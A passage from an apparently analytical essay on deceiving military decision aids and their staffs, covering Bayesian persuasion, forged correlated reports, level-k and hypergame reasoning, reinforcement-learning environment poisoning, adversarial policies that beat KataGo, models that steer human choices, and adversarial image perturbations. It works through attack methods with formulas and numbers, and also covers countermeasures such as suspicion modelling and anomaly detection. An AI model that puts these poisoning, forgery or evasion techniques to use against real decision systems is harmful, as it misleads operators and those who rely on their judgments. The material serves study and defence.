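*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies cases between these extremes, in which a report follows the official rule with some probability and otherwise contains whatever the sender chooses. In the brigade example, the initiator would send "north" whenever it could choose the report. The brigade moves only if false "north" signals accompany at most 3/7 of southern attacks, so the official rule has to apply at least 4/7 of the time, or about 57 per cent. If the rule applies at least that often, the initiator can still move the brigade 60 per cent of the time, but if it applies less often, the brigade never moves.

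Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that an initiator who cannot commit never gains more than one who can, as long as the target reasons correctly. In the example, 60 per cent is therefore the most that any communication, honest or dishonest, can achieve against such a target. If an initiator does better, the target must be wrong about something, such as where its reports come from.

The example also treats the place of the attack as a fact outside the initiator's control. Usually an attacker is lying about its own plans. *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2003) models that case, starting from the Allied feint at Calais before the Normandy landings. Standard game theory has trouble explaining why such lies work, because an enemy with accurate expectations would discount them. In Crawford's model, some players reason only to a limited depth, and in some of the main cases fully rational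 players exploit them without falling for lies themselves. The German command fell for the feint, and according to *Feints*, nineteen German divisions stayed at the Pas de Calais after the Normandy landings had begun.

### Forged reports

Now suppose the initiator can freely forge reports, and the target is a decision aid that does not account for forgery. The aid initially puts the chance of a northern attack at 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9. In its records, reports of bridging equipment in the north were three times as common before northern attacks as before southern ones, so each such report has a likelihood ratio of 3. The aid treats every report as independent, so it multiplies the odds by 3 each time one arrives.

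The initiator plants three forged reports. The odds become

(1/9) × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27/9 = 3,

or 3 to 1, a probability of 75 per cent. If the aid recognised that all three came from one source, it would multiply only once. The odds would be 3 to 9, a probability of 25 per cent, and the brigade would stay where it is.

Even 25 per cent is too high. The likelihood ratio of 3 comes from genuine reports, but an enemy who forges reports may send the same ones whichever attack it is planning. Such reports are equally likely before either attack, so their likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability should stay at 10 per cent. Recognising that the reports share a source removes most of the error, but the analyst must also recognise the forgery to remove the rest.

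The number of reports a forger needs grows slowly with the probability it wants the aid to assign. Two reports are enough to reach 50 per cent and four to reach 90 per cent. Even if each report is weak, with a likelihood ratio of only 1.2, thirteen push the aid past 50 per cent, although none would look important by itself.

*Persuasion with Correlation Neglect* (Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin, 2022) proves a much more general result about this mistake. The target knows how accurate each source is but wrongly believes that the sources are independent. With enough sources, the initiator can bring the target arbitrarily close to any belief the initiator wants, with probability approaching 1. The initiator can choose a different belief for each true state of the world.

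In one example, the initiator simply wants the target to be wrong. For the brigade, attacks in the north and south are equally likely, and the staff acts on a belief once its probability reaches two-thirds. With a single source, the initiator can mislead the staff at most a third of the time. With ten sources, each correct 60 per cent of the time, it can mislead the staff two-thirds of the time. Before a northern attack, it arranges for all ten to point north in one case out of three. In the other two cases, four point north and six point south, and a staff that treats them as independent puts the chance of a southern attack at about 69 per cent, which is enough to act on.

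On average, six of the ten sources are right, as the staff expects. An audit of any one source would find it as accurate as claimed, because the deception lies entirely in how the sources vary together. A staff that knew the joint pattern could detect the deception, since in this example it could always work out the truth from the number of sources pointing north.

Levy and colleagues describe their analysis as a worst case, in which the initiator controls every source, has as many as it needs and keeps to a fixed plan, while the target never notices any connection. Real initiators rarely control all of a headquarters' sources. The forgery example needs only three sources, but its target is even more gullible, because it is also wrong about whether the reports are real.

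### Staying one level ahead

The aid in that example never considers what the initiator is thinking. Level-*k* reasoning, the modern form of the degree of reflexion, describes targets that do. Level 0 makes some obvious choice, and each higher level picks the best reply to the level below. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, write this as

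*a*ₖ = BR(*a*ₖ₋₁),

where *a*ₖ is the choice of a level-*k* player and BR, the best response, is the choice that pays most against the one in brackets. A related model, the cognitive hierarchy, has each player expect a mixture of all the lower levels.

The standard experiment is a guessing game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Level-0 players guess at random, so their average is 50. Level-1 players pick two-thirds of that, or 33, level-2 players pick 22, and level-3 players pick 15. *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) gives the general formula for a level-*k* player's pick as 50 × (2/3)ᵏ, which approaches 0 as *k* increases.

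Teo (2026) reports in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* that people's first guesses in the original experiment clustered near 37, while frontier language models in a 2025 study guessed around 18. In a large group that averages 37, the winning number is about 25, so a level-2 player's guess of 22 would beat the models' 18 even though the models reason further.

*Reflexive Games in Management* (Schumann, 2018) gives a starker example. A monster chases you towards two caves, one twisting and one straight, and catches you if it picks the same cave as you. The twisting cave is the obvious refuge, so a monster that anticipates this goes there. You escape if you think one level further than the monster and take the straight cave. If you think two levels further, you go back to choosing the twisting cave and the monster catches you.

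Schumann calls a game reflexive if at least one player bases its choice on an assumption about how deeply the other reasons. He credits Lefebvre with the first formulation, and Dmitry Novikov and Aleksandr Chkhartishvili with the later game theory. If you know nothing about the monster's mental abilities, you have no way to choose a level of reasoning. He calls this the reflexivity paradox. One way out is to toss a coin, which the monster can't influence and which gives you an even chance whatever its level. A headquarters that placed its reserve by lot would also be immune to reflexive control, but it would have to ignore its genuine intelligence.

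In another of Schumann's examples, two stockbrokers rely on expert systems, an older kind of advisory software. A network administrator secretly copies both systems and sells each broker a copy of his rival's. He then offers each broker the news that his rival has his system, then the news that the rival knows about the copy he bought, and so on. Each piece of news could change which trade is best, and the series has no natural end.

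To stay one level ahead, the initiator must know the target's level, which the target's behaviour may not reveal. In the cave game, level-1 and level-3 monsters make the same choice. Zhang and Sarkar therefore built four games in which different levels lead to different choices, up to a depth of nine or ten, and tested four language models from 2026 on them. When told the opponent's level, three of the models chose exactly the right action in 71 to 93 per cent of trials, depending on the game. The fourth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did so in only 41 to 54 per cent, but its choice was almost always within one level of the right one.

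When the models had to work out the level from 30 of the opponent's past moves, their accuracy stayed at 80 per cent or more in one game but fell to between 10 and 18 per cent in another and below 3 per cent in a third. This suggests that current models can carry out the layered reasoning that reflexive control requires, but are less reliable at working out how many layers a particular target uses.

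A fixed level would make the initiator's task easier. Teo tested the Qwen 2.5 models, an older open family, in a ten-round game in which players decide how much to contribute to a shared pot. People gradually gave less as they saw what others did, but the models' contributions stayed flat or rose. Teo concludes that these models settle on a level from the type of game and do not revise it during play. This may not hold for newer and larger models.

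### Playing different games

Level-*k* players disagree about how deeply the other side reasons, but they agree on what the options are. In a hypergame, the two sides are playing different games as each sees them. Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025), in *A Survey on Hypergame Theory*, trace the idea to work by Bennett in 1977 and define a hypergame as

*H* = (*N*, {*Gᵢ*}),

where *N* is the set of players and *Gᵢ* is the game that player *i* believes is going on. Each *Gᵢ* has its own list of players, its own list of actions and its own ranking of outcomes for each player.

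One example is a game of rock-paper-scissors in which one player does not know that scissors exists. That player should always choose paper, which beats rock and ties with itself. A rival who knows this plays scissors and wins every time. The survey compares this to a 1979 hypergame analysis of the fall of France in 1940, when the French command did not seriously consider a main German attack through the Ardennes.

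An option the target hasn't recognised is more dangerous than one it considers unlikely. Bayes's rule multiplies the starting odds by the strength of the evidence, so odds that start at zero stay at zero. Suppose the attacker plans to land troops behind the headquarters, but the target's decision aid lists only "north" and "south". The aid will assign every boat and parachute it detects to one of those two, and its probabilities will still add up to 100 per cent.

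In a first-level hypergame, no player realises that the others see the game differently, while in a second-level hypergame at least one player does. Reflexive control needs at least the second level, because the initiator has to know both its own game and the one the target sees. A hypergame is in equilibrium when each side's choice is a best reply in the game it sees, so the target sees no reason to change its choice. The initiator therefore has to make the target see a game in which the choice the initiator wants is the target's best one.

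Hypergame theory is better at explaining surprises than predicting them. It began as a way to analyse past conflicts, and it usually ranks outcomes without assigning them numbers. Trencsenyi and colleagues reviewed 49 studies that applied it to software agents and found that practical systems often used simplified versions.

### Changing what pays

Research on environment poisoning treats the same problem mathematically. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. In *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) study an attacker who changes the environment the program learns from, so that the behaviour the attacker wants becomes the most rewarding. A card sharp does this to a human victim by losing the first few hands on purpose.

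Suppose a decision aid learns from exercises where to send the reserve. Its environment is *M*₀ = (*S*, *A*, *R*₀, *P*₀), with the following parts:

- *S* is the set of states, meaning the situations the aid can be in, such as "radio traffic rising in the north".
- *A* is the set of actions, such as "send the brigade north" and "hold it".
- *R*₀(*s*, *a*) is the reward for taking action *a* in state *s*.
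- *P*₀(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′.

A policy, π, assigns an action to every state, and ρ(π, *M*) is the average reward per step that the policy earns in environment *M* over the long run. The attacker wants the aid to adopt the target policy π†. If it can change only the rewards, it looks for a new reward function *R* that solves

minimise ‖*R* − *R*₀‖ₚ

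subject to ρ(π†, *M*) ≥ ρ(π, *M*) + ε for every other policy π,

where *M* = (*S*, *A*, *R*, *P*₀) is the poisoned environment. The double bars measure the size of the change. With *p* = 1 they add up all the changes to individual rewards, and with *p* = ∞ they take only the largest. The margin ε is how much better the wanted policy must be than any other. Keeping the change small makes the attack harder to detect.

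The simplest case has only one state. Holding the brigade earns an average reward of 3, sending it north earns 1, and the margin ε is 0.5. The attacker must close the gap of 2 and add the margin, so it has to shift the rewards by 2.5 in total. To keep the largest single change small, it raises the reward for going north to 2.25 and lowers the reward for holding to 1.75. In the field, the attacker could do this by letting the brigade win small victories in the north and inflicting slightly more harm on it when it holds.

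Alternatively, the attacker can leave the reward for going north alone and cut the reward for holding to 0.5. This is a larger single change, but it has an advantage against a program that is still learning, because the attacker intervenes only when the program tries the unwanted action. As the program learns to avoid that action, its experience becomes mostly genuine, and Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the average size of the attacker's changes per step falls towards zero.

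A direct search would have to compare π† with every other policy, and with 100 states and two actions in each, there are about 10³⁰ of these. Rakhsha and colleagues show that checking only the 100 policies that differ from π† in a single state is enough. In their simulations, solving the reward problem for 100 states took less than a second.

In the other version of the attack, the attacker leaves the rewards alone and changes the transition probabilities *P*₀, so that unwanted actions lead to bad situations more often. The attacker minimises ‖*P* − *P*₀‖ₚ under the same condition on ρ, and no transition probability may fall below a fixed fraction δ of its original value. Changing rewards can always produce the wanted policy in this model, but changing transitions sometimes cannot. For example, if all situations give about the same reward, it matters little where an action leads. In a simulation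 with four states, the transition attack became impossible once ε exceeded 0.85.

The attacker needs to know the original environment exactly, but not the program's learning algorithm. The attack relies on the program being good at finding the best policy, however it does so, which makes a more competent learner easier to steer. Tikhanychev's inverse problem has the same structure, with the changed rewards as the information *v* and the target policy as the result *r*.

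Rakhsha, Radanovic and Devidze (2020) extended this work in *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* by giving the attacker control over both rewards and transitions. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends the work to two-agent settings, which are closer to a military contest, and cites later research on the limits of poisoning and on policies with certified resistance to it.

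### What the initiator needs

All these models give the initiator advantages that a real one would have to earn.

| Model | What the initiator must know | What it must control | What the target must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian persuasion | The target's starting belief, and the belief at which it acts | The rule that links signals to the truth | Know the rule and trust the initiator to keep it |
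| Forged reports | The same two beliefs, and the weight the target gives each report | Several inputs that seem separate | Treat the reports as genuine and independent |
| Level-*k* reasoning | The target's level and its idea of the obvious choice | Its own choice or visible moves | Stay at that level |
| Hypergame | The options and preferences the target recognises | Evidence that might reveal the difference | Take its own view of the game as complete |
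| Environment poisoning | The original rewards and transitions | The results the program learns from | Learn from those results as if they were genuine |

Small errors in this knowledge can ruin a plan. The threshold in the brigade example depends on the target's payoffs, and is 0.5 only if the headquarters considers both mistakes equally bad. If it thinks wrongly stripping the south is three times as bad as missing a northern attack, it will move the brigade only when its belief in a northern attack reaches 0.75. The best possible rule then moves the brigade 40 per cent of the time. An initiator who still believed the threshold was 0.5 would set *q* at 3/7, raise the target's belief to only 0.5, and never get the brigade to move.

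A cautious initiator can allow for misjudging the target, for example by setting *q* at 0.3. The signal "north" then raises the headquarters' belief to about 59 per cent, and the brigade moves 51 per cent of the time if the threshold is below 59 per cent. This margin lowers the chance of success by nine percentage points.

### A little suspicion

Bayesian persuasion works even when the target knows exactly what the initiator is doing, but a small amount of suspicion is enough to defeat forgery. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows how to calculate the effect of suspicion by adding to Bayes's rule a small probability that a hidden fault affects all the evidence at once.

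Suppose genuine reports point north with probability 0.6 before a northern attack and 0.2 before a southern one, which gives the likelihood ratio of 3. Let *c* be the probability the aid assigns to the enemy controlling the whole channel, in which case every report points north whatever the enemy is planning. After *n* reports that all point north, the odds of a northern attack are

(1/9) × [(1 − *c*) × 0.6ⁿ + *c*] / [(1 − *c*) × 0.2ⁿ + *c*].

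The table gives the resulting probability of a northern attack, starting from 10 per cent.

| Reports, all pointing north | No suspicion | *c* = 1% | *c* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 24% | 22% |
| 2 | 50% | 45% | 33% |
| 3 | 75% | 58% | 33% |
| 4 | 90% | 57% | 27% |
| 6 | 99% | 38% | 17% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 15% | 11% |

A suspicion of just under 2 per cent keeps three forged reports from raising the probability of a northern attack to the 50 per cent threshold. Adding more forgeries soon weakens the deception, because ten genuine reports would rarely all agree. If the aid also assumes that the enemy forges northern reports only when it plans to attack in the south, ten of them at *c* = 1% lower the probability to about 6 per cent, below where it started.

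Gunn and colleagues found the same pattern in police line-ups. If one line-up in 10,000 is biased against the suspect, ten witnesses who all pick him are weaker evidence of guilt than three. They also cite a rule of ancient Jewish law under which a defendant went free if the judges condemned him unanimously.

But an initiator who knows how the aid allows for deception can exploit that too. The aid in this example is designed on the assumption that all reports from a captured channel agree. If the initiator forges four reports that point north and one that points south, the aid treats the channel as clean and counts all five as genuine. The odds are then (1/9) × 3⁴ × 0.5 = 4.5, a probability of 82 per cent, which is higher than any number of extra confirmations could produce.

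Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, look for a more general protection. In their formal models, an agent cannot correctly model an opponent who reasons more deeply than it does, but it can notice when the opponent's behaviour does not fit any type of opponent it can model. The agent then stops relying on its beliefs about the opponent and switches to a defensive policy, such as refusing offers in a bargaining game even when this lowers its own payoff. In simulations of two simple games, the threat of this response deterred deeper reasoners and led to more equal results. The researchers concede that a deeper reasoner can also take this detection into account, but say that it has less freedom to exploit its victim.

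Suspicion can also make the headquarters disregard true reports. At *c* = 5%, three genuine reports of a northern attack leave the aid's estimate at 33 per cent, and the brigade stays put. An enemy planning to attack in the north might therefore let the headquarters discover one clumsy forgery, to make it distrust the accurate reports that follow.

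## Learning how the target decides

An initiator who wants the reserve brigade to go north has to know in advance what the decision aid will recommend when given forged reports. Even if the reports fool it, the aid might recommend going north, splitting the brigade or flying a drone over the river to check. In Tikhanychev's notation, the initiator needs a usable approximation of *Q*, the target's processing.

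Published doctrine is the easiest source to obtain. It describes what a staff is supposed to do, though real staffs depart from it. An initiator that captures or buys a copy of the system can test inputs in private as often as it likes. If the target built its system on a public base model, the initiator can get the same model, but not the data and settings the target added. Exercises and past battles show how the staff and the software behave together. An initiator with a feedback channel can also send a signal and watch the response. In *Countering Intelligence Algorithms*, Phillips and Pohl recommend decision theory, including behavioural economics, as a catalogue of how people decide, which can help in countering a rival agency's algorithms. The initiator can use such a catalogue to form hypotheses about a particular staff, but still has to test them.

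### Two probes that worked on people

A probe is a signal the initiator sends mainly to see how the target reacts. In May 1942, US Navy codebreakers knew Japan was about to attack a place it called "AF". Analysts at Pearl Harbor thought AF was Midway, a small American island base, while some officers in Washington suspected Samoa, Hawaii or the US West Coast. According to the US National Security Agency's short history *Water Shortage* (2021), Admiral Chester Nimitz could not commit his limited forces on a hunch.

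Jasper Holmes, an analyst who knew about Midway's water supply, suggested a test. The Navy would tell Midway, over an undersea cable that the Japanese could not intercept, to report by uncoded radio that its water plant had broken down. Soon afterwards, American codebreakers in Melbourne read a Japanese report that the air unit at AF had only enough water for two weeks. They circulated the report on 22 May.

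The test worked because each theory about AF predicted a different result. If AF had been Samoa, the Japanese would have reported Midway's water shortage under some other name. The Americans could also predict the response with some confidence, because the Japanese listeners had nothing to decide and routinely passed on what they heard. Nimitz learned from the test where to expect the Japanese attack, though the message did not steer it.

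In *Revisiting the Dispute over the Identification of "AF" as Midway*, Parker explains that he searched Nimitz's message files and war diary and found no trace of the order to Midway. After he published this, Donald Showers, a retired admiral, wrote to Parker that he had been sitting at the next desk when Holmes proposed the idea. The intercepted Japanese report is good evidence that Midway sent the message. But the evidence for who thought of it comes from the memories of people who were there, and they disagree about details such as whose desk they were standing at.

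On the night of 5 January 2025, a command post at Pokrovsk in eastern Ukraine did not know whether the Russians had already taken a trench at Kotlyne that its men were due to occupy the next day. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, Maurin (2026) describes how he radioed the command post for help, pretending to be in the trench. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers coming out of a bunker with a third, unarmed person, apparently a prisoner, and checking the trench. This showed that the Russians held the position and were listening to the radio. Maurin's side then steered them by pretending to hold some positions while it evacuated survivors from others.

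At Midway and Kotlyne, the targets gave away information by doing their jobs properly. The Japanese reported promptly, and the Russians went to verify a suspicious call. If the Russians had stayed in the bunker, the command post would have learned little, because the lack of response could have meant that the trench was empty, that the Russians weren't listening, or that they suspected a trick.

Maurin's account is first-hand but comes from one participant, who has since founded a company that develops decoys. He saw people react to a fake call, but he describes the effect of such signals on automated classifiers as his proposal, "not an observed result".

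### Programs that train against a fixed opponent

An initiator with a copy of the target's software can run millions of private probes instead of a few risky ones. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) showed what this makes possible in games between simulated robots. The adversary could change what its opponent saw only by moving its own body. It could observe the opponent's actions without limit but could not look inside the opponent's program.

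The method depends on the victim's behaviour staying fixed. In a two-player game, the next state depends on the current state *s*, the adversary's action *a*_α and the victim's action *a*_ν. If the victim follows a fixed policy π_ν, its action is simply another effect of the state, and the adversary faces a one-player problem with the transition rule

*T*_α(*s*, *a*_α) = *T*(*s*, *a*_α, *a*_ν), where *a*_ν is drawn from π_ν(· | *s*).

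The adversary can solve this by trial and error, without having a theory of what the victim believes or choosing a degree of reflexion.

In one game, a runner tries to reach a line and a blocker tries to stop it. A normal blocker won 47 per cent of games. An adversarial blocker that only lay on the ground in contorted positions won 86 per cent. Gleave and colleagues then replaced the runner's view of the blocker with a fixed picture of a typical starting position. With this view, the runner beat the adversary in 99 per cent of games, but did worse than before against a normal blocker. The adversary was therefore winning because of what the runner saw. Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1 per cent of games, so strange behaviour alone was not enough.

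The adversaries trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3 per cent as many as the victims had needed. But results varied between victims. In a sumo game, an adversary that knelt in the centre of the ring made one victim fall over in 88 per cent of games. Against two other victims, the adversaries won 62 and 45 per cent of games, less than ordinary opponents did.

These robots were not especially good at their games, so their weakness might have reflected poor skill. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, which plays the board game Go far better than any human. The researchers could run KataGo's neural network on any position but could not read its internal numbers. Their adversary planned its moves by using that network to predict KataGo's replies.

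The adversary first learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games this way when KataGo played without looking ahead. A simple rule limiting when KataGo could pass stopped the trick completely, so Wang and colleagues trained a new adversary against the repaired version. The new adversary got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo usually rated its chance of winning above 99 per cent for most of the game and often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

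KataGo's strength depends partly on its number of "visits", meaning how much it searches possible continuations before each move. At 4,096 visits, where it already plays well above the level of the best humans, it lost 97 per cent of 1,000 games to the new adversary. At ten million visits, which can take more than an hour per move, it still lost 72 per cent of 50 games. Yet the adversary plays Go so badly that human amateurs beat it. Training it took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

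Attacks like this can transfer from one program to another, but their success depends on who carries them out. Without further training, the adversary won only 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, because it still predicted their moves as if they were KataGo. A Go expert on the team then learned the method by studying the adversary's games. Playing without computer help, he won more than 90 per cent of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot run by someone else, and he also beat Leela Zero. Other people have used the method against several more programs. This suggests that an initiator who practises on a commercial copy should look for a weakness it can understand and adapt, because a fixed list of inputs may fail on the target's own version.

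### Attempts to repair the weakness

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions like those in the attack. The old adversary then won almost no games. After more training against the updated KataGo, the adversary won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different version of the same attack.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences more thoroughly in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first was the developers' own approach, which by then included over twice as much training on such positions. The second was a nine-round contest in which an adversary and a defender took turns to improve. For the third, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the network's design was to blame. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

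| Defended program | Visits per move | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo of December 2023, trained on attack positions | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo of May 2024, with more such training | 65,536 | 56% |
| Winner of the nine-round contest, against an adversary trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| The same program, against the contest's last adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

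The defences did make attacks harder. The adversary that won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits won only 4 per cent at 4,096. Each defender also learned to beat the adversaries it had already met. In the nine-round contest, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. But most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring trick, which a human beginner can learn to avoid after a short explanation.

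All these adversaries could practise on the defended program for as long as they needed. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest defences that keep updating the program while it is in use, so that an attacker no longer faces a fixed target. But Gleave and colleagues point out that developers of safety-critical systems usually freeze a model after testing it, so that retraining doesn't introduce new faults.

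Researchers have since found the same kind of weakness in other games. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes a program that scored 240 when playing with a copy of itself. A new training method found a partner that reduced the score to 4.6 by exploiting the program's hidden reliance on the two players always moving around each other clockwise. The method also prevents the adversary from simply ruining the game for both sides, as earlier adversaries tended to do.

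In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), the attacker removes some of the victim's options at chosen moments. This attack did more damage than random removal, and within one family of poker games its advantage grew from 2.2 times to 4.8 times as the games became more complex. Longer training did not help the victims recover, and the attack transferred to other programs.

In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), card-game programs that were closely matched when they played each other ended up 28 percentage points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them. The researchers ran only one such test per program, so the exact gap is uncertain. Still, an army or company choosing between two decision aids could easily miss a difference of this kind if it compared them only on ordinary cases.

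### Steering people with a model of their choices

A person cannot sit through millions of practice rounds, so Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained an adversary against a model of human choices instead. They recorded people doing a task normally and trained a small neural network to predict each person's next choice from their earlier choices and results. They then froze this network, trained the adversary against it by reinforcement learning, and tested the adversary on new people recruited online. The network needed only three to ten cells, its basic memory units, to model human choices in each task.

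| Task | People used to build the model | New people tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose left or right 100 times | 484 | 157 | 70% of choices went to the adversary's side |
| Press a key for one shape, hold back for another | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors on average, against 9.5 with a random order |
| Invest money with a partner over ten rounds | 232 | 209 with a greedy adversary, 155 with a fair one | Each adversary moved the earnings towards its own goal |

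In the choice task, people clicked left or right, and each click brought either a small reward or nothing. Before each click, the adversary decided which sides would carry a reward. Its goal was to make people prefer one particular side. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each side, so it could not give its preferred side more. But people saw only the result for the side they picked. The adversary placed rewards on its preferred side when the model predicted that the person would choose it, and used up the other side's rewards when the person was unlikely to choose that side. Once someone had settled on the preferred side, the adversary rewarded them less often and saved the remaining rewards to draw them back if they switched.

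With equal rewards, one might expect an even split rather than 70 per cent. The adversary did somewhat better against its own model, at 76 per cent. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the people they tested may have differed from those they modelled.

They also built an adversary against Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, and it drew 73 per cent of the algorithm's choices. When they swapped the two adversaries, the one built for people drew only 55 per cent of the algorithm's choices, and the one built for the algorithm drew 58 per cent of the choices made by the model of people. An attack designed for the decision aid may therefore have little effect on the officer who reads its recommendations, and vice versa.

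In the key-pressing task, people pressed the space bar for a common shape and had to avoid pressing it for a rare one, which appeared in 10 per cent of the 350 trials. The adversary chose only the order of the shapes, without any information about the person's responses. It put more of the rare shapes near the end, when people made more mistakes. The 2.2 extra errors were an increase of about 23 per cent over a random order, but they affected less than 1 per cent of trials. Dezfouli and colleagues excluded anyone who made 32 or more errors, so the result applies to fairly attentive people.

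The investment task most resembles a confidence trick. In each round the person received 20 units and could send some of them to the adversary. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the adversary decided how much to return. The greedy adversary repaid generously at first to build trust, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random. The same method can also serve a harmless purpose. In some cases the fair adversary also began with high repayments, but it used them to bring the two sides' total earnings closer together.

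The left-or-right task came from a competition that *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) launched to test whether mathematical models can influence people more effectively than general psychological principles. The competition's results are the closest thing to a replication. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) reports on 3,521 people, each of whom faced one of the competing algorithms.

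Their own entry won, drawing 69.8 per cent of choices from 262 people to the side it was meant to promote, almost exactly the share Dezfouli and colleagues had achieved. But they designed it by hand, without a trained model of human choice, from the idea that people like regular patterns. It rewarded the promoted side at regular, slowly lengthening intervals, and broke the pattern whenever the person tried the other side. People earned about 25 rewards, no more than they would have earned by clicking at random.

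The experiment confirms that an algorithm can shift about 20 choices in 100 on this task. It also suggests that a good hunch about people can be as useful to an initiator as a model built from data on hundreds of people. Feedback helped less than one might expect. The winning algorithm, which reacted to each person's choices, beat the best schedule fixed in advance by about five percentage points.

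### From the laboratory to a headquarters

People in the choice task made 100 decisions in a few minutes, and the adversary could recover from a bad one on the next. A headquarters might commit its reserve only once in a battle. To tell whether a staff falls for a certain signal 70 per cent of the time or only half the time, an attacker would need nearly 50 trials by the usual statistical standards, all against the same staff in similar conditions.

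The staff and the software would change long before then. Officers rotate, new commanders bring different habits, and developers update the models. Even in Go, an attack that worked on the latest version of KataGo failed to transfer to a much earlier one. The initiator's model of the staff may also be least accurate during an attack, which almost by definition puts the staff in an unfamiliar situation. Dezfouli and colleagues note that their model learned from people doing the task normally, so its predictions could be poor once the adversary pushed people into such situations.

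Feedback from a battlefield is also much weaker than a click on a screen. Suppose the attacker parks bridging vehicles beside a northern river to find out whether the staff trusts that kind of evidence, and at first considers either answer equally likely. A staff that trusts it would send a patrol to look 80 per cent of the time, and one that doesn't would send a patrol anyway 20 per cent of the time. If the attacker sees a patrol, the probability that the staff trusts the evidence rises to 80 per cent. If the attacker sees none, the probability falls to 20 per cent if it would notice every patrol, but only to 40 per cent if it would notice just half of them.

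A patrol also doesn't show whether the decision aid flagged the vehicles or an officer overruled the aid. *Position* (2025), a paper on human factors in attacks on AI-assisted decisions, argues that researchers must study the person and the system together, and presents an attack that relies on timing. KataGo played alone, and the people in the choice task had no adviser, so neither result shows how an officer and an aid will behave together.

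Access to the enemy's communications would help a great deal, as reading German signals helped the Allies in the Second World War. Without it, the initiator has to rely on reactions the target may have staged. A headquarters that recognises a probe can send a patrol to the river so that the attacker sees it, and leave the brigade in the south.

The experiments are a better guide to some civilian systems. A trading program or a hiring tool may make thousands of similar decisions with the same software, and an outsider can often see the results within minutes or days. Someone who wants to steer such a system can send it many small, inexpensive inputs and reuse the ones that work.

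## False signals at the input: decoys, altered images and fake market orders

Suppose the initiator has learned that the headquarters treats bridging equipment as a sign of a coming attack. The initiator wants the decision aid to report such equipment beside the northern river, but has only ordinary trucks there. It can disguise the trucks, broadcast a false position, or add a pattern to the trucks that makes the model misclassify them.

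### From a truck to an alert

A drone flies over the river, and its camera records a truck as a grid of numbers. A detection model draws a box around the truck and scores each possible label, giving perhaps 0.90 to "truck" and 0.04 to "bridging vehicle". The software keeps the label with the highest score, adds the time and coordinates, and puts a symbol on the map. If the software is set to alert staff when it finds three bridging vehicles within a kilometre of each other, three vehicles labelled as trucks won't trigger an alert.

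The initiator makes a decoy by bolting a dummy bridge section onto each truck. The camera and the model work as designed, but the model identifies a bridging vehicle, and so does an officer who opens the image. A decoy is most likely to fail when the headquarters checks something the initiator didn't imitate, such as heat or tyre tracks.

A spoofed position report bypasses the camera and enters where software combines its sources. Ships, aircraft and some vehicles broadcast their own positions, and software often plots these broadcasts without any proof that they are true. In June 2021, public ship-tracking data showed the British destroyer *Defender* and the Dutch frigate *Evertsen* sailing to within about two nautical miles of Sevastopol, the Russian naval base in Crimea. Live webcams exposed the tracks as false by showing both ships moored in Odesa.

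An adversarial example fools only the model. The initiator paints a pattern on the truck's roof, and the model gives its highest score to "bridging vehicle", while a person still sees a truck with an odd roof. An officer who checks the image can catch an adversarial example more easily than a good decoy. The initiator depends on nobody checking the image, which is more likely when the staff works mainly from symbols on a map.

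### How to calculate a false label

Let *x* be the original image, *f* the model and *t* the label the attacker wants. The attacker looks for a change δ that solves

minimise *L*(*f*(*x* + δ), *t*) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The loss *L* measures how far the model's answer is from *t*, so a small loss means that the model confidently gives the label the attacker wants. The condition limits each pixel's change to at most ε, which keeps the alteration hard to see. This is a targeted attack. In an untargeted attack, the attacker maximises *L*(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*), where *y* is the correct label, so any wrong answer counts as a success.

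Tiny changes can be enough because their effects add up across many pixels. Suppose the image has 10,000 pixels and "truck" leads "bridging vehicle" by 3 points on the model's internal scale, or odds of about 20 to 1 (e³). The attacker changes each pixel by 1 per cent of its range, in whichever direction favours "bridging vehicle". If each change moves the gap by only 0.0005 points, together they move it by 5. "Bridging vehicle" now leads by 2 points, or odds of about 7 to 1. Real models are less regular, but the effects add up in a similar way.

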